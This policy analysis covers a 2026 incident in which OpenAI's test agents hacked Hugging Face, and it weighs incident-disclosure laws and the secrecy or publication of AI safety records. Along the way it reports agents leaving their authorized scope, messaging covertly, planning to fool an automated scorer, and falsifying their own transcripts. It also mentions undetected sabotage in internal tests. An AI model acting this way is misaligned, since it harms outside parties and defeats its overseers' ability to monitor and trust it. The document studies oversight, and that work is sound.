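From July 11 to July 13, 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The public probably knows more about this incident than about any other safety failure at a frontier developer, though none of that knowledge came from a regulator's file. The table lists the main documents in the order they appeared.

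| Date in 2026 | Document | What outsiders learned from it |
|---|---|---|
| July 16 | Hugging Face's blog post | An AI agent had broken in, but the company didn't know whose |
| July 21 | OpenAI's first statement | The agents ran on OpenAI's models |
| Late July | Hugging Face's technical post-mortem | What the agents did on its systems |
| August 5 | OpenAI's talk at the Black Hat security conference | Agents had been exchanging unauthorized messages since May |
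| August 26 | OpenAI's technical report | Which warnings OpenAI's staff had before the break-in |
| August 26 | Analysis by three outside researchers | How the agents reasoned and cooperated |
| November 16 | California's complaint against OpenAI | OpenAI had counted more than 80 losses of control |

### How OpenAI found out

Hugging Face detected the intrusion, stopped it and announced it without OpenAI's help. OpenAI says in its technical report that it contacted Hugging Face on July 17, but only as a customer worried about its own data. Two days later a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity in its research network, and staff traced this to a hacking test called ExploitGym. On July 20 they found Hugging Face login details among files the agents had stored outside the company. Willison (2026) reports in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that Hugging Face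 had already revoked these when OpenAI asked it to, and that OpenAI then realized its own agents were responsible.

The shorter accounts simplify this. In its first statement, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its security team discovered the activity "internally", which is true of the July 19 alert but not of the link to Hugging Face. The California Attorney General leaves out the alert when he writes in his complaint that, by OpenAI's own account, the company learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack.

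OpenAI also revised its description of the main model. On July 21 it called the model "pre-release", and a week later it said the model was a research prototype it had never intended to release. It put the dated correction above the original text, so readers can compare the two. In the same update, OpenAI said it had found nothing else as severe, and only "a small number of cases" in which models had used exposed login details on other services. The later count of more than 80 losses of control doesn't necessarily contradict this, because OpenAI was still searching its records and many of the cases may have been minor. But anyone who relied on the July statement would have badly underestimated the number.

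### OpenAI's technical report

OpenAI's report is 37 pages long according to Fortune (2026), and 38 according to MLex's *OpenAI issues technical report on Hugging Face hack* (2026). OpenAI wrote it from its own logs and its models' outputs. The security firm CrowdStrike helped validate the main findings, but CrowdStrike's own findings aren't public. OpenAI says it retained CrowdStrike to assist its lawyers, so OpenAI may claim that the firm's work is legally privileged. Courts don't always accept such claims. In 2020 a federal judge made the bank Capital One hand over a security firm's report on a data breach.

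The most useful part for a critic is the account of earlier warnings:

- Around May 26, an internal team saw an agent using an unauthorized message board and reaching the internet when it shouldn't have.
- On June 27, an alert led staff to an ExploitGym test in which agents were communicating in the same way. The staff on call advised that the test didn't need to stop.
- On July 5, staff found that agents had gained administrator-level control of an internal service, and took it offline.
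- On July 7, OpenAI resumed its hacking tests. The break-in at Hugging Face began four days later.

OpenAI concedes that some of these signals could have led it to respond earlier. It also says that the leaders responsible for incident response didn't know about the message board or understand its significance at the time. The report summarizes the June 27 alert and the advice to continue, but it doesn't reproduce the text of either or name the people who gave the advice. Outsiders therefore can't tell what the person who made the decision had read. Anyone with the power to demand documents can now use the dates to request the alert, the responders' notes and any record of the decision to resume testing.

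### What the invited investigators saw

The outside analysis, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), is much longer, at 91 pages according to Fortune. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, and Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, another nonprofit that studies AI safety. The paper explains how they got their evidence. They agreed on terms with OpenAI on July 29, took no payment, and spent six days at its offices. They had planned to spend two, but OpenAI invited them back twice because the first data had gaps.

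OpenAI chose the period the researchers could examine, June 26 to July 13, and nearly all the data they reviewed was from July 7 or later. The two sides agreed on seven questions, mostly about what the agents had done and why. OpenAI added the last one, which asked whether the design of the ExploitGym test had contributed to the misbehavior. The terms excluded the quality of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the damage to security, and OpenAI's own investigation and repairs. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode told Mission Local that the researchers had done a good job but had said almost nothing about OpenAI's organizational failures. The public therefore has only OpenAI's account of the May and June warnings, and the researchers didn't check it.

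The main evidence was a set of about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' private reasoning. OpenAI selected the first 285 or so by searching for signs of the intrusion, a method that could easily have missed relevant agents. It later searched for every ExploitGym agent that had used the main message board and supplied 1,196 more transcripts, some of them duplicates. To test whether the set was complete, the investigators took 100 messages at random from the board and looked for the transcript of the agent that had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their set accounted for well over 95 percent of the relevant activity on the board. This was a sensible check on OpenAI's selection, although OpenAI had also supplied the messages.

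The investigators were unusually frank about what they couldn't establish:

- They couldn't run the research prototype, which accounted for about 95 percent of the agents in the attack. GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for the rest.
- They couldn't search OpenAI's systems themselves and had to ask for data.
- They couldn't be sure that the records were accurate. About 7 percent of the transcripts contained actions that the agents had falsified. All the examples they found were small experiments, but they might have missed better ones.
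- They couldn't read most of the material. They gave much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, using about $400,000 worth of access that OpenAI provided free, and they couldn't rule out that Sol had misled them.

The last limitation stands out because Sol had taken part in the attack. The investigators say they had no practical alternative in the time available because many transcripts were millions of tokens long.

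OpenAI could remove any nonpublic information from the analysis. It also suggested changes to the structure and tone, some of which METR (2026) made. METR says that OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions beyond the redactions noted in the analysis. One redaction covers details of how OpenAI trained and used the prototype. METR also published the analysis as a PDF, which is easier to archive than the interactive web version.

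Even under these terms, Wijk and colleagues disagreed with OpenAI about why its models had broken in. OpenAI wrote in both July and August that the models were looking for answers to the test. According to International Business Times UK, Hugging Face's investigators thought so too after reconstructing about 17,600 actions. But Hugging Face could see only what the agents had done on its systems. Wijk and colleagues read the agents' reasoning and concluded that the agents had mainly wanted to learn how the test's automated scorer worked, so that they could fool it. OpenAI let Wijk and colleagues publish this conclusion, which is some evidence of their independence.

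### Did the law require a report?

The finding about the scorer affects whether OpenAI had to report the incident to California. Under SB 53, an incident that injures nobody and does less than $1 billion in damage is reportable only if the model deceived its developer in a way that demonstrates a greater risk of catastrophe. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) applied this test in July and found the answer unclear, partly because nobody outside OpenAI then knew whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing.

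The August analysis showed that many had. But in every case the investigators saw, the agents meant to fool the scorer rather than a person, and they wrongly thought it would read their transcripts. OpenAI could argue that this wasn't deception of the developer. California could reply that a developer's automated checks are part of its monitoring. California's argument seems better, since METR has told Congress that many frontier companies rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor the models they test (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*).

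Arnold and Llerena thought a greater risk of catastrophe would be the hardest part to prove, because the break-in hurt nobody and cost relatively little. But OpenAI's technical report is evidence of such a risk. The company called the incident the first known case of a group of AI agents attacking without authorization, and described their abilities as "a critical shift in the security landscape". It would be awkward for OpenAI to tell other companies this and then tell California that the incident revealed no greater risk.

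Sixteen days before either report came out, Cal OES had announced its view that the break-in didn't qualify. A researcher could ask whether it looked at the question again after August 26, and on what evidence.

The EU's rules are easier to apply in one respect, because the Code of Practice lists cyberattacks among the incidents that companies must report. The main dispute is whether the AI Act's exemption for testing covers the break-in. The Digital SME Alliance argues that it doesn't. OpenAI's technical report strengthens that argument, because it describes how agents running on Sol, the model already on sale, read protected data at Hugging Face. OpenAI could still argue that the harm wasn't serious enough, because Hugging Face said the agents had accessed only five of its customers' datasets, all apparently connected with hacking tests.

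If both sets of rules applied, and OpenAI learned of its models' involvement on July 20, these would have been the deadlines:

| Possible filing | Deadline | Is a filing publicly known? |
|---|---|---|
| Incident report to California, within 15 days | August 4 | No |
| First incident report to the EU's AI Office, within five days | July 25 | No |
| First update to the AI Office, within four weeks of a report on July 25 | August 22 | No |
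| Final report to the AI Office, within 60 days of resolving the incident | October 25, if OpenAI resolved it on August 26 | No |

The European Commission couldn't yet impose fines in July. Its officials say OpenAI told them about the break-in before it became public, but they haven't said whether the company sent a formal incident report. OpenAI also told Bloomberg that it had communicated with law enforcement and other authorities, according to KQED. A federal agency may therefore have a written notice that somebody could request under FOIA, though the agency might refuse if an investigation is open.

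A report to California might have added little, because by August 4 OpenAI had published more on its website than SB 53 requires in a report. New York and Illinois define a critical safety incident as California does, so a similar break-in in 2027 would raise the same question in all three states.

According to Chen, when OpenAI asked California to expand the law, it proposed monitoring models in training or testing for conduct that could get past another company's security and expose its confidential information. That describes what happened at Hugging Face, but the proposal as quoted doesn't mention public reports.

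### What Congress and the states received

House members asked OpenAI for its internal incident logs by August 24, but OpenAI supplied only some of them, on August 31, according to Mother Jones' *Don't be fooled—Congress isn't cracking down on OpenAI* (2026). Congressman Greg Casar wasn't satisfied with the outside analysis either, telling OpenAI that giving "hand-picked investigators six days of supervised access is not public release".

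On September 9 Josh Hawley, the Republican chairman of a Senate subcommittee on disaster management, opened an investigation with a six-page letter to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. CNA's *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face incident* reports that he asked 16 questions and wanted answers by October 1, along with records of OpenAI's policies and its handling of misbehaving AI. In one question he asked about every time since OpenAI's founding that its agents had compromised a test environment or an outside system.

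Hawley's letter is public, but OpenAI's answers don't seem to be. Business Standard's *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that when the investigation began, OpenAI's spokesman pointed to the report it had already published. The letter also needs checking against the documents it cites. MeriTalk's *Hawley Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident* quotes Hawley's correct complaint that the investigators couldn't query the main model. But he also said that OpenAI had "redacted many important details", which is hard to reconcile with the investigators' statement about redactions.

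State officials have made mistakes as well. In August a coalition of 15 states demanded more information from OpenAI. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's announcement, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, said that OpenAI had "released" an experimental model in July, but the model was only ever used inside the company.

California went furthest by issuing subpoenas. In its 31-page complaint, the state alleges that OpenAI responded with public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. If this is accurate, California obtained much less by subpoena than three invited researchers, who received over a thousand unredacted transcripts. OpenAI's spokesman told CBS News that the company had engaged constructively with the attorney general (*California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*). A court may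 still order OpenAI to produce more.

The complaint describes incidents involving the Wikimedia Foundation, the software repository RubyGems and Australian government websites. If OpenAI notified the affected organizations, they should have unredacted copies of what it sent. A researcher can ask the Wikimedia Foundation and RubyGems for those copies, and can make a freedom-of-information request to the Australian agencies.

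### Voluntary reports and compulsory ones

The two August reports appeared 41 days after Hugging Face's announcement. No agency has released anything as detailed about a frontier model. A state investigation would probably have taken longer, and the state might not have released its file.

The public might have learned nothing if Hugging Face hadn't noticed the intrusion and announced it. Australia's government didn't know for 84 days that OpenAI had accessed its Medicare portal, and Google didn't disclose the Gemini break-ins until reporters asked. The outside analysis also depended on OpenAI's consent, and another developer could refuse to give outsiders access. According to The Decoder, METR now wants independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents and to be able to run the models and study their training data, neither of which OpenAI's terms allowed in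 July.

The operator of an American nuclear reactor has no such choice and must notify the NRC of the most serious events within an hour, and of many others within four or eight hours. For a wide range of events, it must also file a written report within 60 days of discovery. In OpenAI's case, that deadline would have been September 18. The report must describe the sequence of events, the causes, the consequences for safety, the planned corrections and any similar earlier events at the plant. A rule like that would have obliged OpenAI to disclose the warnings of May and June. The NRC publishes these reports, apart from some security information. They are usually much shorter than OpenAI's, and the operator writes them, but the NRC has its own inspectors at every operating plant who can check them.

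## Whether the files should be open, and what a usable file would contain

There are serious objections to a law that would make AI developers' incident reports public, as reactor operators' reports are. Some documents could help an attacker or a competitor, and others might never be written if their writers expected the public to read them. But these objections apply to some records much more than others. The US government refused to release any of its 60 pages on pre-release review, which may show how easily officials can use a good reason for withholding one document to withhold the rest.

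### The case for confidentiality

A test report can give readers instructions for causing harm. In 2025 CAISI's testers combined two newly found flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer for its user, with a hijacking attack that worked about half the time, according to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). Publishing such a method before the company fixes the flaws would put users at risk. Findings that could help someone make a biological weapon stay dangerous for much longer, because no software fix can change the underlying biology.

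Anthropic and OpenAI feared that evaluators working in their offices could take secrets to rivals, according to unnamed sources in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. Another source said that judging a model's risk can require some of the information companies most want to protect. For example, an account of how a company trained a model might explain why it misbehaves and also help a competitor copy the model.

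People who argue that secrecy encourages candor usually point to aviation. Since 1976 NASA has run a system through which pilots, air traffic controllers and others can report mistakes and near misses in confidence. The Federal Aviation Administration, which can punish pilots, generally can't use the reports against them, except for accidents or crimes. People therefore report errors that nobody else would have noticed.

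Nathaniel Moran, a Republican congressman from Texas, wants to give AI companies similar protection. His AI Incident Reporting Act would keep their reports from the public and out of most lawsuits against them. In a statement carried by Capitol Releases, he argues that the country has had no clear, formal way to learn when something goes wrong with an AI system.

A developer that dislikes what its testers publish can also stop inviting them. According to Reuters, METR and Redwood Research said the risk of deterring companies from using outside evaluators had affected how they drafted, edited and redacted their analysis of the Hugging Face break-in.

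### The case for openness

Agencies make mistakes, and outsiders who can read the files sometimes catch them. The Atomic Energy Commission adopted its cooling criteria despite its own experts' warnings, and European regulators never requested some of the Tamiflu reports. Critics had to look beyond the agencies' summaries to correct these problems. California's Office of Emergency Services may have made a similar mistake when it decided that the Hugging Face break-in wasn't reportable, but outsiders can't check its reasoning.

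Secrecy can also hide favoritism. When the US government partly lifted its restrictions on an Anthropic model in June 2026, it first restored access for about 100 organizations on an unpublished list. Justin Hendrix, the editor of the nonprofit Tech Policy Press, gave a sworn statement supporting Protect Democracy's lawsuit over the review framework. In *Declaration of Justin Hendrix* (2026), he wrote that journalists couldn't find out whether the government had favored insiders or benefactors, though he didn't claim that it had. He added that participating companies already know what the framework contains, while the press and public don't.

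Michelle De Mooy, a policy consultant, accepts that some testing methods should stay classified. But De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, notes that export-control rules have for decades published thresholds for encryption and computer hardware. Companies could tell whether the rules applied to them, and the government's methods of assessment stayed secret. She wants the government to publish the same kind of information about AI reviews:

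- which capabilities make a model subject to review
- how long a review can last, and what happens when the time runs out
- how the government chooses the organizations that get access
- how many models it reviewed each year, for how long, and with what results

Jake Taylor, who according to Hendrix was responsible for establishing CAISI, wants public, standardized testing tools and thinks their benefits outweigh any risk of helping adversaries. This seems right for general methods, but less so for the exact test questions, since developers could train their models on the answers.

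### Which documents each argument covers

Aviation is a poor model for keeping everything secret. NASA's confidential system for reporting near misses mainly protects individuals, and NASA publishes a searchable database of their reports without names. When an airliner crashes, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates and opens a public docket of evidence.

An AI version could protect an engineer who reports a failed safeguard and still publish the file on a break-in at another company. But removing names would work less well because there are so few frontier developers.

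The trade-secret argument is strongest for training methods and weakest for results. Under the definition from the Public Citizen case, OpenAI's method of training Astra could be a trade secret, but how often Astra gets past a safeguard probably couldn't.

The fear that companies will stop cooperating matters only while testing is voluntary. It does not justify withholding rules the government wrote itself. The table applies these distinctions to the main kinds of record.

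| Record | Best reason to withhold it | A reasonable rule |
|---|---|---|
| Thresholds for reviewing a model | Developers might aim just below them | Publish them, but not the test questions |
| Final procedures and time limits | None that covers the whole document | Publish them |
| Names of early-access partners | Hackers might target them | Publish them, with exceptions for specific threats |
| Working attacks | Criminals could copy them | Wait until developers have fixed the flaws, or indefinitely for weapons |
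| Test questions | Developers could train on them | Show them to vetted researchers, and publish them after retiring the test |
| Scores and failure rates | Companies might refuse voluntary tests | Publish them |
| Training methods | Competitors could copy them | Show them to auditors |
| Employees' reports of near misses | Employees might fear punishment | Publish them without names |

### Designs between open and closed

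A company that files a document containing trade secrets with the NRC must mark the passages it wants to protect and attach an affidavit from an officer or an authorized senior manager. The affidavit must address whether the company has kept the information confidential, whether it is available elsewhere, and how its release would harm the company. Even when the claim is valid, the NRC can publish the information if the public's right to understand a decision outweighs that harm.

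SB 53 requires developers to describe and justify their redactions, but not under oath. A manager who must sign an affidavit has more reason to hesitate before hiding an embarrassing paragraph. Companies can still reuse standard wording, so requiring affidavits works only if the agency reads them critically.

Companies that file with the NRC normally supply a redacted public version at the same time. The European Medicines Agency's publication policy works similarly. Readers don't have to make a request, and nobody has to redact a thousand pages years later.

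Delaying publication makes sense for records of security flaws. Under OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025), the company privately reports flaws it finds in other people's software and usually publishes them only with the software maker's consent. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for such flaws, gives software makers 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing the details. A fixed deadline would be safer for AI records too, because a developer that can refuse consent can delay publication forever. The length of the delay should depend on the danger, since Hendrix is right that records of a policy lose much of their value once officials have decided.

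Vetted researchers could use a secure reading room for records too sensitive to publish. Yale University's YODA Project offers similar access to data from drug and medical-device trials. Researchers submit a plan, and Yale, not the company, decides whether to approve it. They normally analyze the data on a secure platform without downloading it and agree to make their findings public. Transcripts of AI tests could go on a similar platform, as long as the developer didn't choose the readers.

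An independent auditor can read everything and publish a summary. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) used a version of this design. Developers gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning, and to private information about how they used and monitored AI. METR wrote a confidential report for each company, the companies decided which private facts it could disclose, and METR then wrote a public report. This arrangement needed no new law, but it let each company keep its worst facts out of the public report.

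### What became of the embedded evaluators

In September 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company with access comparable to an employee's. He said they should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Sam Altman responded by promising "employee-like access" at OpenAI. This would be a big change from 2025, when OpenAI said in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* that it reported outside testers' findings in its system cards "where possible and relevant".

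The negotiations were harder, and Reuters reported that as late as October 5 both companies wanted strict control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic replied that this didn't describe all its discussions, and that its previous evaluators had controlled their own conclusions and what they published. For new firms, it kept the right to comment on and approve reports. OpenAI said it wanted to redact confidential information but not to approve the full text.

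Anthropic chose Faculty, which belongs to the consulting firm Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that Anthropic pays for the work directly and that the two companies already had a joint business group. In an open letter, a group of evaluators had argued that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. If Faculty counts as a new evaluator, Anthropic may also be able to approve Faculty's reports.

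Anthropic was also discussing pilots that nonprofits would fund themselves, but it isn't clear how many could afford to. "To a degree, the problem, as always, is money," the computer scientist Suresh Venkatasubramanian said in CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026).

OpenAI announced its own arrangements on November 16 in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The details in the table come mostly from thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, which quotes the announcements at length.

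| Assessor | What it examines | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months |
| METR | Misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | One run, and a narrower study than METR had proposed |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks, and no publication of results about internal-only models |
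| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Mainly serves OpenAI's own researchers |

OpenAI said the assessors would receive some of the resources its researchers use, including source code, training data and monitoring systems, depending on the assessment, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. That is much more access than most outsiders have ever had, but less than an employee has. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. An investigator might expect to find the modern equivalent of the Rosen memo in those messages.

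Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with an employee OpenAI hasn't approved in advance. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more people, that no standards for this work exist yet, and that it expects to deepen these relationships, according to an NPR story carried by Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

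Under Apollo's publication terms, OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but it can't request a redaction just because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. It can't publish something it learned from an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can prove it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can disclose the refusal. Requiring confirmation or proof keeps rumors out of the reports, but it could also keep out an employee's dissent if nobody put it in writing.

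Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) complains that in many cases OpenAI can also approve members of the assessors' teams. The magazine's parent organization is suing OpenAI over copyright, but the complaint is reasonable. thezvi welcomes the assessments and thinks OpenAI chose well, but notes that none of them checks whether the company follows its own safety commitments. Altman's promise of employee-like access remains unfulfilled, and none of the four assessors appears to have published findings yet.

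### Disclosure clauses in the bills before Congress

Congress could replace these private agreements with a law. The broadest proposal is the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a discussion draft that Republican Representative Jay Obernolte and Democratic Representative Lori Trahan released on June 4, 2026. It includes reporting duties, mandatory outside audits and whistleblower protections, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). For three years, it would also block state laws that specifically regulate AI model development, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

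In July Obernolte and Trahan turned one part of the draft into a bill, the FRONTIER Act (Washington Examiner, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). The bill would require a yearly audit of whether each large developer follows its own framework (US House of Representatives, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). The developer would have to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days.

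The largest developers would also have to hire a government-licensed organization to assess whether their safeguards are adequate, with a report at least every six months. Federal officials and participating state attorneys general could ask the Commerce Department to review redactions in these reports, but the public couldn't. Material the developers and assessors gave the department under this part of the bill would be exempt from FOIA.

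The FRONTIER Act would let a developer require its yearly auditor to work on the company's premises and restrict note-taking and copying. These limits would protect secrets, but an auditor without notes would find it hard to defend a disputed finding.

The bill would give developers 72 hours to report critical safety incidents to the Commerce Department. Such incidents include any loss of control of a frontier model, even if nobody gets hurt, so the bill would probably have covered the Hugging Face break-in. The reports would be confidential, but the FOIA exemption for audits doesn't mention them. A requester could therefore argue for their release, though the government would probably claim that they contain confidential business information.

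*Congress moves at tech pace*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, points out that the FRONTIER Act leaves out the earlier draft's whistleblower protections. The critique also says the sponsors' summary lists California's SB 53 and the New York and Illinois laws among those the bill would override. An investigator could lose access to some state records before any federal ones became available.

Moran's bill, the *AI Incident Reporting Act* (US House of Representatives, 2026), would collect more kinds of information and release less of it. Developers would have seven days to report dangerous capabilities as well as incidents, including near misses that only luck prevented from causing harm. The Commerce Department would then notify ten congressional leaders and committee chairs. The reports would be exempt from FOIA and from state and local records laws.

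Governments also couldn't use a report to regulate or take enforcement action against the company that filed it, except to enforce the reporting law itself or respond to a danger. A state could still sue over an incident, but only with evidence it had obtained without using the company's own account, which might be the best one available. This protects the company that controls the system, which goes well beyond protecting a nervous pilot.

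Neither bill seems close to passing. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill-tracking entry, still listed that bill as pending in committee in September. Moran's went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee on June 25, according to LegiScan's *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026). Both will expire in early January unless Congress passes them, as will a 2025 bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes how the 2025 bill would make developers submit their most powerful models to the Department of Energy for testing before release. That bill would come closest to creating a file like those kept on drugs, though outsiders would still need a right to read it.

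### A file for checking one claim

Apollo is assessing four claims about OpenAI's models, one of which is that they "have not attempted subversion during internal use". Suppose an outsider wanted to check this claim for GPT-6 Astra. Testing the public product wouldn't help, because the claim concerns what happened inside OpenAI. The outsider would need evidence that someone had looked at all the relevant activity and would have recognized an attempt. A usable file would contain at least these documents:

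| Document | What an outsider could check | Who should see it |
|---|---|---|
| The claim in writing, with a definition of subversion that predates the search | Whether OpenAI narrowed the definition after finding a problem | Everyone |
| A register of Astra's internal sessions, with dates, model versions, tools and gaps in monitoring | How much activity the claim covers | Auditors, with totals for everyone |
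| Every monitoring alert, with the staff's decision on it | Whether staff dismissed a real attempt | Auditors, with totals for everyone |
| Results of tests in which staff planted acts of subversion | How often the monitors miss one | Everyone, except for details of the methods |
| A random sample of sessions, with Astra's reasoning and separate system logs | Whether the monitors missed anything | Vetted researchers |
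| Employees' warnings and objections, with dates and replies | What managers knew | Everyone, without names if the authors prefer |
| A signed conclusion, with its limits and sworn reasons for each redaction | Who is responsible, and what they couldn't establish | Everyone |

Like the FDA's list of antidepressant trials, the register shows what might be missing. The outsider should draw the random sample from the register so that OpenAI can't choose the sessions. Separate logs are necessary because some agents in the Hugging Face case falsified their own transcripts. The planted tests matter because Astra sometimes carried out sabotage undetected in OpenAI's own tests.

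Even a complete file couldn't prove that Astra had never attempted subversion, although a single confirmed attempt would disprove it. If researchers read 3,000 random sessions and found no attempts, they could be 95 percent confident that the true rate was below about one in 1,000 (the usual shortcut is three divided by the sample size). If they would recognize only half of all attempts, the limit would double to one in 500. In a hypothetical million sessions, that would allow for up to 2,000 attempts. The researchers could still reasonably say that attempts were rare.

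Evaluators also sometimes have to admit they can't reach a conclusion. Apollo declined to give a formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6, according to Apollo Research's *Scheming research*. The published list of records for the first stage of its OpenAI work includes monitoring systems and "flagged behaviors", but no full register and no sample of sessions that the monitors didn't flag. Apollo plans to cover internal use in its second report, so it may still get these records. If it doesn't, its terms let it say which questions it couldn't assess.
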